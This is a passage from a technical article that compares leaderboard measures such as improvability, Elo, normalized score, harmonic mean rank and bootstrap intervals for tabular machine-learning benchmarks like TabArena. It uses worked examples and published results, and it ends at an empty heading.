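Improvability is the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the lowest error that any model achieved on the same dataset:

improvability = (error − best error) / error × 100%

If a model's error on a dataset is 0.10 and the best model's error is 0.08, its improvability is 20%. The best model on a dataset gets 0%. A leaderboard averages these percentages over datasets, so every dataset still counts equally. A lower average is better. Erickson and colleagues introduced the measure with TabArena.

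Improvability is expressed as a percentage of the model's own error. *TabPFN-3* describes it as how much worse a model is than the best one, which is easy to misread. A model with twice the best error has an improvability of 50%, although most people would call it 100% worse.

Elo ranks P above Q because P wins on 30 of the 51 datasets, but improvability ranks Q higher. Q's improvability is only 0.1% on the datasets P wins, compared with 20% for P on the 21 that Q wins.

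P: (30 × 0% + 21 × 20%) / 51 = 8.2%

Q: (30 × 0.1% + 21 × 0%) / 51 = 0.06%

P leads by 62 Elo points, but Q is much closer to the best error on average. The two measures disagree like this only when one model wins often by small margins and loses less often by large ones. If wins and losses are about the same size, the measures usually agree.

### How improvability treats large gaps

Improvability can't exceed 100%, and it rises fastest when a model's error is just above the best model's. It is 9% for an error 10% above the best, 50% for an error twice the best, 90% for ten times, and 99% for a hundred times.

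Improvability rises steeply as a model's accuracy first falls below the best model's, then levels off, as an invented example from evaluma shows. On one dataset, the best model has an accuracy of 0.96, so its error is 0.04. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 has an improvability of 80%, and one with 0.55 has 91%, so losing another 25 points of accuracy adds only 11 points of improvability. On a second dataset with the same best accuracy, a model at 0.93 already has an improvability of 43%, although it is only three points below the best.

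Because improvability has an upper limit, one complete failure on a benchmark with 51 datasets adds at most 2 points to a model's average, so a software bug on one dataset can't ruin it. But the limit also means that improvability, like Elo, hardly distinguishes a bad prediction from an absurd one.

### Normalized score and relative error

TabArena also reports a normalized score, which uses the median model on each dataset as a second reference point:

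normalized score = (median error − error) / (median error − best error)

The best model gets a normalized score of 1 and the median model gets 0. Models below the median would get negative scores, but these are set to 0 before averaging, so a model far below the median scores the same as one just below it. At TabArena's launch, all three k-nearest neighbours entries had a normalized score of 0.000, while their improvability ranged from 45.3% to 54.1%.

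The normalized score also doesn't reflect how far apart the best and median models are. If their errors are 0.1000 and 0.1002, a model with an error of 0.1001 scores 0.5 and has an improvability of 0.1%. If their errors are 0.10 and 0.20, a model with an error of 0.15 also scores 0.5, but its improvability is 33%. With only two models, the median is halfway between their errors, so the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, however small the difference. P would score 0.59 and Q 0.41, which ranks them in the same order as Elo.

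Researchers in forecasting often use a third measure, which divides each error by that of a fixed baseline model on the same dataset. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, average these ratios with a geometric mean. They multiply the ratios for all D datasets together and take the Dth root:

average relative error = (r1 × r2 × … × rD)^(1/D)

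With the geometric mean, halving the error on one dataset cancels doubling it on another. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so if two models' error ratios on two datasets were 0.5 and 2, each model would look 25% worse when the other was the baseline. With the geometric mean, changing the baseline multiplies every model's average by the same number, which does not change the ranking. With P as the baseline, Q's average relative error is 0.913, or 8.7% lower than P's.

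Bosch and colleagues also limit each ratio to between 0.001 and 5 to reduce the influence of outliers. Over their 50 datasets, one result a hundred times worse than the baseline would raise a model's average by 9.6% without the limit, but only by 3.3% with it. The lower limit is much looser, so an error of zero on a single dataset can still cut the average by 13%.

The three measures treat large gaps quite differently. In this example, the median model is also the baseline, and its error is 1.5 times the best:

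| Error, as a multiple of the best | Improvability (lower is better) | Normalized score (higher is better) | Relative error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 99% | 0 | 5 |

### A large Elo lead with almost the same error

Bosch and colleagues compared ways of combining the forecasts of 11 models into one. These are six of their results for forecasts that give a range of likely values:

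| Method | How it combines the forecasts | Elo rating | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer stacking | Blends several combination methods | 1306 | 0.945 |
| Linear model | Learns a weight for each model | 1220 | 0.947 |
| Stacker model selection | Picks one combination method | 1157 | 0.973 |
| Performance-based average | Weights models by their earlier accuracy | 1130 | 0.963 |
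| Nonlinear model | Trains LightGBM on the forecasts | 1046 | 1.011 |
| Median | Takes the middle forecast | 1000 | 1.000 |

Multi-layer stacking leads the linear model by 86 Elo points, so it should have the lower error on about 62% of datasets. But its average error is only 0.2% lower. In the researchers' breakdown by dataset, most methods came within 20% of the best on 39 of the 50 datasets, and multi-layer stacking typically ranked first or second on these. On the other 11, where the methods differed widely, it tended to do badly. A few large losses therefore canceled most of the advantage from its many small wins.

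Further down the ranking, Elo and average error order some methods differently. The nonlinear model is 46 Elo points above the median forecast, but its average error is 1.1% higher. Stacker model selection is 27 points above the performance-based average, but its error is about 1% higher. Bosch and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so differences of this size could partly be luck.

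### Where the rankings part in TabArena

Elo and improvability put the same two entries first and the same ten last in TabArena's launch table. In between, some entries move by several places:

| Entry | Elo rating (place) | Normalized score (place) | Improvability (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 (1) | 0.537 (1) | 6.4% (1) |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1552 (2) | 0.502 (2) | 6.7% (2) |
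| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1532 (3) | 0.452 (4) | 8.3% (joint 6) |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1489 (4) | 0.433 (6) | 7.6% (3) |
| TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled | 1414 (11) | 0.476 (3) | 8.3% (joint 6) |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1292 (22) | 0.184 (21) | 14.4% (28) |
| XGBoost, default | 1229 (27) | 0.115 (27) | 12.4% (joint 21) |

LightGBM's Elo is 43 points higher than CatBoost's, which means it should have the lower error on about 56% of datasets. But CatBoost is closer to the best error on average, so LightGBM's losses to it were probably larger than its wins. LightGBM also has the better normalized score, which would make sense if its worst results were below the median, where that score doesn't fall any further.

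I wouldn't call this a clear win for CatBoost, though.

The difference is 0.7 points. Over 51 datasets, that adds up to about 36 points, so a single dataset on which LightGBM's improvability was 36 points higher would account for all of it.

Elo and improvability disagree more about EBM and the default XGBoost. EBM, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up separate effects of single columns and pairs of columns so that people can inspect them. It is 63 Elo points ahead of XGBoost but 2 percentage points further from the best error. EBM may fall far behind on datasets where the answer depends on more complicated combinations of columns, though we can't confirm that from averages alone.

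TabPFNv2's rank changes for a different reason. It couldn't run on 18 datasets, and TabArena gave it the default random forest's results there. Under Elo, it loses many matches on each of those datasets. Improvability instead counts how far the random forest is from the best result, which averages 21.0% over the whole benchmark. If the 18 datasets were typical, they account for about 7.4 of TabPFNv2's 8.3 points, and its improvability on the 33 datasets it could handle was only about 1.4%. The normalized score penalizes the missing results even less, because the random forest is nearly always below the median and scores almost 0, and no result can score lower. TabPFNv2 is therefore eleventh by Elo, joint sixth by improvability and third by normalized score, mainly because the measures penalize missing results differently.

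### Image models in GeoBench

evaluma makes the same comparison for the 14 image models and 19 tasks about the Earth's surface, which come from a benchmark called GeoBench. These are the top five by Elo:

| Model | Place by Elo | Place by mean score | Place by improvability | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinov3_convnext_large | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7.4% |
| convnext_xlarge_fb_in22k | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6.0% |
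| dinov3_vitl16 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9.0% |
| convnext_large_fb_in22k | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6.9% |
| clay_v1_base | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6.8% |

The model dinov3_vitl16 ranks third by Elo but ninth by improvability, the largest difference among the 14 models. According to the tutorial, this is because it wins many matches but often loses by a wide margin. Its seventh place by mean score supports this explanation because the mean, unlike improvability, isn't divided by the error and so can't exaggerate small gaps on easy tasks.

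A single task can move a model this far. With 19 tasks, an improvability of 50% on one of them adds 2.6 points to the average, which would be enough to move clay_v1_base from second place to ninth. Someone choosing between these models would learn more from finding out which tasks dinov3_vitl16 failed on than from either ranking.

### Near-perfect and noisy datasets

Dividing by the error exaggerates small differences when the error is close to zero. If one model has a ROC AUC of 0.999 and another has 0.998, their errors are 0.001 and 0.002, and the second model's improvability is 50%. Out of 10,000 pairs of a "yes" case and a "no" case, the first model puts 10 in the wrong order and the second puts 20. Few users would notice, but on a benchmark of 51 datasets this adds about one percentage point to the second model's average improvability, more than the difference between LightGBM and CatBoost.

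Log loss has the same problem. Suppose two models both predict every category correctly, but one gives each correct answer a probability of 98% and the other gives 99%. The first has about twice the log loss of the second, so its improvability is again about 50%. If the best error is exactly zero, every model with a nonzero error has an improvability of 100%, regardless of how large its error is.

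On noisy datasets, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose house prices have random variation of about $10,000 that no column in the table can explain. One model misses the predictable part of the price by $1,000 and another misses it by $3,000. The squares of the random and avoidable errors add up, so the RMSEs are $10,050 and $10,440, and the second model's improvability is 3.7%, compared with 67% without the noise.

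evaluma describes improvability as the percentage of a model's error that is still left to remove. That is only true relative to the models in the table. Nobody knows how much of the best model's own error is noise, and if all the models are equally bad on a dataset, they all get 0%.

### One percentage for different kinds of error

TabArena averages improvability over all three of its kinds of error. A figure of 20% means something different for each:

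| Error | Example of 20% improvability | What the best model does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus ROC AUC | 0.10 against 0.08 | Puts 8% of yes-no pairs in the wrong order instead of 10% |
| RMSE | $50,000 against $40,000 | Has a typical miss that is $10,000 smaller |
| Log loss | 0.50 against 0.40 | Gives the correct answer a typical probability of 67% instead of 61% |

There is no obvious reason to treat these as equal achievements. The result also depends on the form of the error. If TabArena squared its RMSEs, the percentages on regression datasets would be higher, and those datasets would influence the average more.

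### What a new best model does to the others

A model's improvability can change even when its own errors don't, because a new model may set a lower best error. Take two models and two datasets:

| | Error on dataset 1 | Error on dataset 2 | Average improvability | After model C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 45% |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 25% | 37.5% |

Adding model C, which has an error of 0.05 on the first dataset and 0.15 on the second, makes both older models score worse and puts B ahead of A. Improvability equals 1 − best error/error, so when C halves the best error on the first dataset, it also halves the difference between A and B there, from 50 percentage points to 25. A's advantage on that dataset then counts for less than B's on the other. The geometric mean of relative errors avoids this problem, since A's is 8.7% lower than B's with or without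 C.

Improvability figures can't be compared between old and new versions of a live leaderboard, or between different benchmarks. Koddenbrock and colleagues report that the best model on RamanBench, TabPFN v2.5, has an improvability of 19.0%, against 5–9% for the top models on TabArena. The next two models on RamanBench have 26.6% and 30.5%, and all the others exceed 40%. The researchers conclude that models have a lot of room to improve on Raman spectra.

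The researchers may be right, but the figure only measures how often and by how much other models beat TabPFN v2.5. It would be high if different models suited different kinds of spectra, as they also suggest, even if nobody could improve on the best model for each kind.

Luck also raises improvability. The lowest of 28 measured errors is likely to be low partly by chance, especially on small test sets. RamanBench's median dataset has 235 spectra, with about 47 used for testing in each of three splits. If 28 equally good models had errors that varied independently by around 5%, the lowest would typically be about 10% below the average, so the models' average improvability would be about 10% despite there being no real difference between them.

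### Dividing by the score instead of the error

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, use a variant that avoids both the near-zero problem and the moving best model. They had AI agents write alternative code for parts of tabular models, and measured how much the extra options helped on 45 datasets. Their relative improvement compares a model with a fixed reference, usually a tuned basic neural network, and divides by the reference's score as originally reported. For AUC, this is

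relative improvement = (AUC − reference AUC) / reference AUC × 100%

An increase in AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 now counts as a 0.1% improvement. The researchers chose this form because dividing by 1 − AUC would inflate small changes on datasets where models are close to perfect.

The drawback is that ordinary gains in AUC also look small. Going from 0.90 to 0.92 removes 20% of the error but counts as 2.2%, while a 20% cut in RMSE counts as 20%. Of the 45 datasets, 23 use AUC and 20 use RMSE, so regression's influence on the average is much larger than its share of the datasets.

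Sergazinov and colleagues report that the gains were clearest on small and medium regression datasets and describe classification as more saturated, but part of that apparent saturation could come from the formula. The basic neural network gained 3.7% on small regression datasets and 2.1% on small classification datasets. At an AUC of 0.80, however, a 2.1% improvement removes about 8% of the error. The classification average also mixes metrics, because one of its ten datasets uses log loss. A 20% cut in log loss on that dataset would by itself add 2 percentage points to the average.

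Relative improvement has no lower limit either. A model with ten times the reference's RMSE on one dataset scores −900% there, which lowers its average over 45 datasets by 20 points. The same failure could raise its average improvability by at most 2.2 points.

Even this measure can disagree with Elo. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex generate the options for the basic network five more times, and the new versions averaged an Elo rating of 1141 and an improvement of 0.97%. The released version had a lower rating, 1095, but a larger improvement, 1.28%. The difference in improvement may be due to chance, because 1.28% is within the margin of error for the five new versions.

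## Does Elo favour consistent models over specialists?

At TabArena's launch, the tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 won the most datasets but came only eleventh by Elo, while RealMLP came first by Elo and won only one. The launch table of Erickson and colleagues has several contrasts like this:

| Entry | Elo rating (place) | Datasets won | Mean rank | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 (1) | 1 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
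| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1552 (2) | 4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1489 (4) | 0 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled | 1414 (11) | 11 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| TabDPT, default | 1298 (21) | 7 | 20.3 | 4.8 |

TabPFNv2's 18 filled-in results partly explain its Elo ranking. TabDPT is a clearer example of a specialist because it ran on all 51 datasets. It won seven of them, as many as the top four entries combined, but its average place on the other 44 datasets was about 23rd out of 44 entries, which left it 21st by Elo.

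### Harmonic mean rank

The last column of the table is a kind of average that gives much more weight to places near the top. For N datasets, on which a model's places are r1 to rN,

harmonic mean rank = N / (1/r1 + 1/r2 + … + 1/rN)

A lower harmonic mean rank is better, as with mean rank. Suppose one model comes first on one dataset and 40th on another, while a second model comes fifth on both. The first model has the worse mean rank (20.5 against 5) but the better harmonic mean rank (1.95 against 5).

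A first place adds 1 to the sum in the formula, a second place adds 0.5, and a 44th place adds 0.02. Moving from second to first on a dataset therefore helps more than moving from last to second. TabPFNv2's 11 wins make up about two thirds of its sum, and its bad places lower its score only slightly. Erickson and colleagues include the measure because a model that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad is more likely to be useful alongside other models than one that is always mediocre.

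The drawback is that luck heavily affects the top models' scores. If the top two models on a dataset have almost the same error, a tiny difference determines which gets 1 and which gets 0.5.

Harmonic mean rank can separate models that have almost the same Elo rating. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 TabArena entries, including the foundation models TabFM and Causilo. These two have Elo ratings of 1781 and 1780, and the same mean rank of 12.3. But TabFM's harmonic mean rank is 3.7 and Causilo's is 7.0, so TabFM must have more ranks at the very top and more poor ranks that offset them in the mean.

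### Which models does each dataset need?

Tschalzev and colleagues argue that a benchmark should also identify the models needed to get the best available result on every dataset. For each of their 27 TabArena models, they used the tuned and ensembled version if one existed.

On each dataset, the model with the lowest average error shares first place with every model that it doesn't significantly beat in their Wilcoxon test. Each model then falls into one of four categories on that dataset:

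- **Irreplaceable:** it is alone in first place.
- **Sufficient:** it shares first place with at least one other model.
- **Fallible:** the median model is significantly better.
- **Redundant:** it is behind the leaders, but not significantly worse than the median model.

Suppose five models have average errors of 0.100, 0.101, 0.110, 0.112 and 0.150, and every difference is significant except those between the first and second models and between the third and fourth. The first two models are sufficient, the next two are redundant, and the last is fallible. Without the second model, the first would be irreplaceable.

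A model's irreplaceability score is the number of datasets on which it is irreplaceable, and its fallibility score is the number on which it is fallible. Its sufficiency score is the number on which it ranks first, including ties.

Tschalzev and colleagues compared these scores with the usual leaderboard measures. Elo, mean rank and win rate put the models in nearly the same order, and normalized score, improvability and harmonic mean rank largely agreed with them. Of the new scores, fallibility agreed most closely with the usual measures and irreplaceability least. The researchers conclude that leaderboards mostly measure how well a model avoids bad results.

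The choice of models for this comparison probably exaggerates the contrast. The correlations cover only models in the top ten by Elo, improvability, irreplaceability or sufficiency. A model with a poor Elo rating could get into that group only by doing well on another measure, which lowers the correlation between the two measures.

### How a model can lead without winning a dataset

Tschalzev and colleagues also added invented models to the leaderboard. One finished in the same place on every split of every dataset, and they raised that place step by step, starting from last. By the time it was always sixth, it ranked first by both Elo and mean rank, even though it didn't have the lowest error on any split.

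Another invented model came first on some datasets and last on all the others. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on every one of the leaderboard's five main measures except harmonic mean rank.

One can reproduce both results by counting wins in the table from Cheng and colleagues. Adding an invented model makes 100 entries, so each entry has 99 opponents per dataset. A model that is always sixth beats 94 of them every time. The best real entry, Kumo-Tabular, has a mean rank of 6.2, so a steady 6.0 is enough to lead. A model that is first on 31 datasets and last on 20 beats everyone on the 31 and nobody on the 20, an average of about 60 opponents:

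| | Always sixth | First on 31, last on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins per dataset, out of 99 | 94 | 60.2 |
| Mean rank | 6.0 | 39.8 |
| Place by Elo and mean rank | 1st | 27th |
| Harmonic mean rank | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Place by harmonic mean rank | 6th | 1st |

A model that came either first or last on each of the 51 datasets would have to come first on 44 to reach the top ten in the Elo ranking, and on 48 to top it.

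Last place is an extreme assumption, because a model good enough to win 31 datasets is very unlikely to lose to k-nearest neighbours on the other 20. Even if it placed 50th on those 20, in the middle of the table, it would rank only 12th by Elo.

Elo doesn't reward consistency in itself. A model that always finishes exactly in the middle gets the same rating as one that is first on half the datasets and last on the other half, because each place gained is worth one win anywhere in the table. Specialists do badly because a model near the top has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Among 100 models, going from sixth place to first gains five wins, while dropping from sixth to last loses 94. A specialist therefore needs about 19 first places for every last place to match a model that is always sixth.

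### What the categories reveal about real models

Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. TabICLv2 made the most recent big gain and is irreplaceable on nine datasets. CatBoost is irreplaceable on three, and TabPFN-2.6, ModernNCA, TabDPT and SAP-RPT-OSS on one each. The other three are TabPFN-2.5, TabM and TabSTAR. TabSTAR's result may not be genuine, because its developers trained it on some of TabArena's datasets.

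RealMLP, the leader at launch, is never the only model in first place on a dataset. It shares first place on only two datasets, which puts it 13th by sufficiency, but it rarely does badly and has the second-best fallibility score. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA are each the only model in first place on at least one dataset, but they fall behind the median model on many others.

Models with similar ratings can be good at different things. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 score similarly on the usual measures, yet each is irreplaceable on several datasets where the other isn't. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar case in TabArena's launch results, where two of the top models have the same range of expected ranks on a new dataset but rank differently on the individual datasets.

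Tschalzev and colleagues also traced how the results changed over time, starting with older models and adding 20 newer ones roughly in order of release. TabPFNv2 would have been irreplaceable on 17 datasets when it came out, which they call the first huge breakthrough by foundation models. It is now irreplaceable on none, because later models have matched or beaten it. On nine datasets, none of the newer models improved on the older ones' performance.

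### How far to trust the categories

The example of TabPFNv2 shows how much irreplaceability depends on which models are in the table. A model loses the status once anyone adds a close copy of it. Tschalzev and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since someone who submits a randomly altered version of the best open model can get a high Elo rating but won't be irreplaceable. However, the original loses its status too, so they suggest crediting whichever model reached first place earliest. They also warn that foundation models are the largest group in the table, which gives that group more chances to come first.

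The categories depend on the Wilcoxon test, which can miss real differences, so many models can count as sufficient on a noisy dataset even when one is better. A stricter significance level puts more models in shared first place and fewer in sole first place, while a level much looser than 10% treats some lucky wins as real differences. Like Elo ratings, the categories also don't reflect the size of a win.

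### Choosing a single default

Someone picking one model for tables they haven't seen has good reason to want consistency. For example, a company might build a model into software that customers run on their own data, with nobody checking each result. Outstanding results for a few customers won't make up for useless predictions for another. Tschalzev and colleagues accept this, and recommend the usual averages for choosing defaults and judging automated systems.

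*Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own foundation model and AutoGluon, a system that spends up to four hours training and combining many models on each dataset. According to the report, AutoGluon has the higher Elo rating because it consistently finishes near the top, though it is rarely the best. The report calls AutoGluon the safe default and Mitra-v2 the model that more often comes first. Mitra-v2's developers have an interest in describing the results this way, since their model has the lower rating, but the description may well be accurate.

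Combined systems aren't always just safe, though. When Tschalzev and colleagues added AutoGluon to their 27 models, it was irreplaceable on seven datasets.

Even for choosing a default model, Elo isn't an ideal measure of safety, because a model can place low on a dataset without doing badly. TabFM's places vary more than Causilo's, but its errors are closer to the best on average (6.6% improvability against 9.1%), so many of its low places were probably narrow losses.

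### Trying several models

Consistency matters much less to someone who can test several models on their own data and keep the best. Suppose a generalist has an error of 0.11 on every dataset. One specialist has an error of 0.10 on medical tables and 0.20 on financial ones, and another has the reverse. The generalist is the best single choice, but someone who has both specialists can get 0.10 everywhere, provided they can tell which one to use. If the two kinds of table are equally common, all three models have the same Elo rating, because each beats each of the others on half the datasets.

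Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that practitioners start with a model that rarely fails, then test one that often ranks first, and finally try the irreplaceable models, beginning with the highest-scoring. With the models available at the time, this meant TabPFN-2.6, then TabICLv2, then models such as TabPFN-2.5 and CatBoost. The extra tests take time, and a model can win them by luck if the user has little data.

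Specialists also matter to researchers because a model that is uniquely good on a few datasets may contain an idea that others can use, even if nobody would choose it as a default. Erickson and colleagues say that any new model that outperforms the others on at least one dataset is worth publishing. They propose checking this on TabArena-Lite, which takes less compute because it uses one split per dataset. Without a significance test, however, a model could easily meet this standard by chance. If a new model joined 44 others and all 45 were equally good, it would have the lowest error on at least one of 51 datasets about 68% of the time.

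*Beyond IID* uses a significance test to count first places on BeyondArena's 142 datasets. RealMLP has the highest Elo rating, but TabICLv2 is significantly better than the rest on 19% of the datasets and TabPFN-2.6 on 10.5%. The paper allows researchers to report Elo, improvability or the share of first places, depending on their question, and recommends Elo to those with no preference.

### Combining models

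One can also combine several models into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. Erickson and colleagues simulated an ensemble that could draw on all the models in TabArena. For each dataset, they chose 200 candidate configurations based on results on the other 50 datasets. They then built the ensemble in 40 steps, each time adding the configuration that most improved its predictions on validation data (cases held back from training). A configuration could be added more than once, and its weight was its share of the 40 steps.

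The ensemble beat every individual model and also AutoGluon. Its most heavily weighted models weren't necessarily the highest rated, and Erickson and colleagues warn that a leaderboard wrongly suggests that lower-ranked models are unnecessary. They also think the ensemble selection probably favours models that do better on validation data than on test data, so some of the weight may reflect overfitting rather than usefulness.

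A weaker model can improve an ensemble if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model predicts 8. Averaging this with a better prediction of 8.5 gives 8.25, while averaging it with a worse prediction of 13 gives 10.5, which is much closer. For squared error, the gain from averaging two models' predictions p and q is

gain over p = (average squared difference between p and q)/4 − (error of q − error of p)/2

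Suppose two models predict 8 and 13 when the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, and averaging their predictions gives 10.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The gain over the better model is 3.75, which equals a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions (25/4) minus half the difference between the squared errors (5/2). An Elo rating gives some idea of the second term, because it depends on how accurate each model is alone, but it doesn't measure how much the models' predictions differ.

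Jia and Wang (2026), in *Tabra Blends*, measured both terms on TabArena. They blended a small version of Kumo-Tabular, which averages four sets of predictions, equally with either the full Kumo-Tabular, which averages 16 sets and is rated 1995, or a single component of LimiX-2, rated 1922.

| Partner | Elo rating of partner | Gain from disagreement | Loss from partner's higher error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
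| Full Kumo-Tabular | 1995 | 0.09% | −0.15% | 0.24% |
| One LimiX-2 component | 1922 | 1.24% | 0.16% | 1.08% |

The negative loss in the first row means the partner was more accurate than the small Kumo-Tabular. The lower-rated partner still helped more than four times as much, and its blend had the lower error on 37 of the 51 datasets.

The LimiX-2 blend reached a rating of 2064, above all 120 published entries. The highest of those was the full LimiX-2, at 2018. The blend beat it on only 27 of the 51 datasets, and its average error was just 0.1% lower. Jia and Wang explain that most of the blend's 45-point lead comes from doing better against the other entries. Averaging two models with different weaknesses produced a more consistent model, with a higher Elo rating than either.

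Models that win on different datasets don't always combine this well. In *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models on 153 classification datasets. TabPFN-2.5 had the highest accuracy on about 52 datasets and TabICLv2 on about 46, though TabICLv2 had the better average rank. Each of the other four models also won some datasets. But the six models mostly got the same cases wrong. Their average Q-statistic, which is 0 if two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they coincide as far as possible, was 0.961.

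Tanna and colleagues tested six ways to combine models. The best was only 0.18 percentage points more accurate than TabICLv2 alone and took 253 times as much computing, and three were significantly worse than TabICLv2. TabArena's ensemble may have gained more because it also included trees and ordinary neural networks, a mixture that Tanna and colleagues didn't test.

Picking the most accurate of the six models for each dataset in hindsight would have beaten their best ensemble by about 0.25 percentage points. The best model for a new dataset isn't known in advance, so Tanna and colleagues suggest training a small program to predict it from the dataset's properties.

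## How certain is a gap between two ratings?

Jia and Wang's blend led the full LimiX-2 by 45 points on TabArena. On a different set of 51 datasets, the lead would have been larger or smaller, and LimiX-2 might have been rated higher. Leaderboards usually show this uncertainty as a 95% interval around each rating, calculated with a method called the bootstrap.

### From 51 datasets to an interval

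Ideally, one would collect many more sets of 51 datasets, fit the ratings to each set, and see how much they vary. Nobody has that many datasets, so the bootstrap reuses the ones at hand:

1. Draw 51 datasets at random from the 51, putting each one back before the next draw. Some come up two or three times, and about 19 typically don't come up at all.
2. Fit all the ratings to this new set.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 200 times.
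4. Sort each entry's 200 ratings and drop the five lowest and the five highest. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

In the earlier example, P beats Q on 30 of 51 datasets and leads by 62 points. In 95% of redrawn sets, P wins between 23 and 37 times. A record of 23–28 puts P 34 points behind, and 37–14 puts it 169 points ahead. The 95% interval for P's lead therefore runs from −34 to +169, so Q could well be the stronger model.

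For two evenly matched models that play only each other on N datasets, the interval is roughly

±1.96 × (400/ln 10) × 2/√N = ±681/√N

This gives ±95 points on 51 datasets, ±78 on 77, and ±57 on BeyondArena's 142. Reaching ±25 would take about 740 datasets. Intervals on a real leaderboard can be narrower, because an entry's rating depends on its results against dozens of opponents, and luck against any one of them partly averages out.

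With 100 bootstrap rounds, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme ratings. More rounds therefore make the ends steadier, but they don't make the interval narrower.

### Redrawing datasets or single matches

For TabArena's launch table, Erickson and colleagues used 100 bootstrap rounds and cited Chatbot Arena's method, but they don't specify what they redrew. Chatbot Arena redrew single votes. (LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, now uses a formula instead of the bootstrap, according to *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*.) Votes can reasonably be treated as separate evidence because most come from different conversations, but matches on the same dataset are much more closely connected.

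TabArena's 48,246 launch matches come from only 2,244 average errors, one for each entry on each dataset. If A beats B and B beats C on a dataset, A must also beat C there, so the third match adds no information. A dataset that suits a model can also give it dozens of wins at once. At launch, TabDPT's average place was about 20th, but it came first on seven datasets. If its 43 matches on each dataset had been independent, it would usually have finished within six places of its average, and a first place would have been practically impossible.

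If all 48,246 matches were independent, intervals estimated from the launch ratings would be about 27 points each way for most entries and about 52 for the last-placed k-nearest neighbours. The published intervals are about 25 and 47 points. They are also almost equally wide for steady and uneven entries. RealMLP's is +26/−27 and TabPFNv2's is +25/−26, even though TabPFNv2 won 11 datasets and had a random forest's results on 18. This suggests that the launch intervals came from resampling individual matches, which would make them too narrow.

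Later reports are more explicit. *Thinking in Depth* and *Seldon TFM family* both describe a bootstrap over datasets for TabArena, with 200 rounds, and *TabPFN-3* also gives 200. When a round redraws a whole dataset, all its matches come along together, so the connections between them no longer distort the interval. These are the results for some of the same entries on the same 51 datasets:

| Entry | Rating at launch | Interval | Rating in *Thinking in Depth* | Interval |
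|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 | +26/−27 | 1558 | +46/−45 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1552 | +21/−29 | 1501 | +50/−46 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1532 | +29/−26 | 1483 | +32/−34 |
| CatBoost, default | 1432 | +27/−24 | 1410 | +48/−43 |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | +0/−0 | 1000 | +55/−66 |
| Linear model, default | 856 | +36/−29 | 897 | +77/−149 |

The newer table has 37 entries instead of 44, which would make the intervals only about a tenth wider. LightGBM's interval hardly changes, presumably because its rank varies little between datasets. The linear model's interval is more than three times as wide as in the older table.

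Neuralk-AI reports a similarly wide interval for its model Seldon+, which has a rating of 1534 (+50/−52) on BeyondArena's 77 classification datasets with random splits. An interval of ±25 on 51 datasets should narrow to about ±20 on 77. This interval is instead twice as wide as ±25, most likely because of redrawing datasets. The two benchmarks also have different entries and anchors, so one can't say exactly how much each difference contributes. Seldon+ ranks first on these datasets, only 5 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

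On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, the interval for Seldon+ grows to +126/−89. Halving the number of datasets alone would widen it to only about ±73. The rest of the increase probably comes from Seldon+ being near the top of the table, where a few more or fewer losses change a rating a lot.

### Narrow intervals that don't mean much

evaluma redraws the matches within each dataset. Its tutorial describes the result as uncertainty about which datasets drive the ranking, but every dataset keeps its full weight in every round, so the interval leaves out exactly that. In the example with seven datasets, running each model three times per dataset narrows model B's interval from 1151–2771 to 1217–1475. Repeated runs do reduce measurement noise. But there are still only seven datasets, and the interval doesn't reflect how different the next seven might be.

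Repeated splits have the same limitation. According to *Beyond IID*, BeyondArena uses 60 splits for its smallest datasets. This gives a more precise estimate of error on those datasets but no information about others. TabArena now has separate matches for each of its 816 splits. Redrawing those matches one at a time would narrow the intervals to about ±8 points, even though no datasets had been added.

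Another kind of interval measures only how much the order of the results affects the ratings. For TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, *Thinking in Depth* takes its interval from the spread of game-by-game ratings over 30 random orders of the datasets. olmo_tap, software for evaluating language models, uses 500 orders, following the advice of Boubdir and colleagues to shuffle at least 100 times. A smaller K would narrow this spread and a joint fit would remove it, but neither would add evidence about the models.

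A bootstrap over datasets is better than any of these, but it treats the datasets as a random sample of the tables people care about. Erickson and colleagues chose the TabArena datasets by hand, and foundation models that dominated on most of them lost to RealMLP on 20 similar datasets in BeyondArena. The bootstrap intervals also leave out luck in tuning, because every tuned entry is selected from one fixed set of 200 random configurations. Erickson and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the benchmark needs more datasets for statistical power.

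### Why the random forest has no interval

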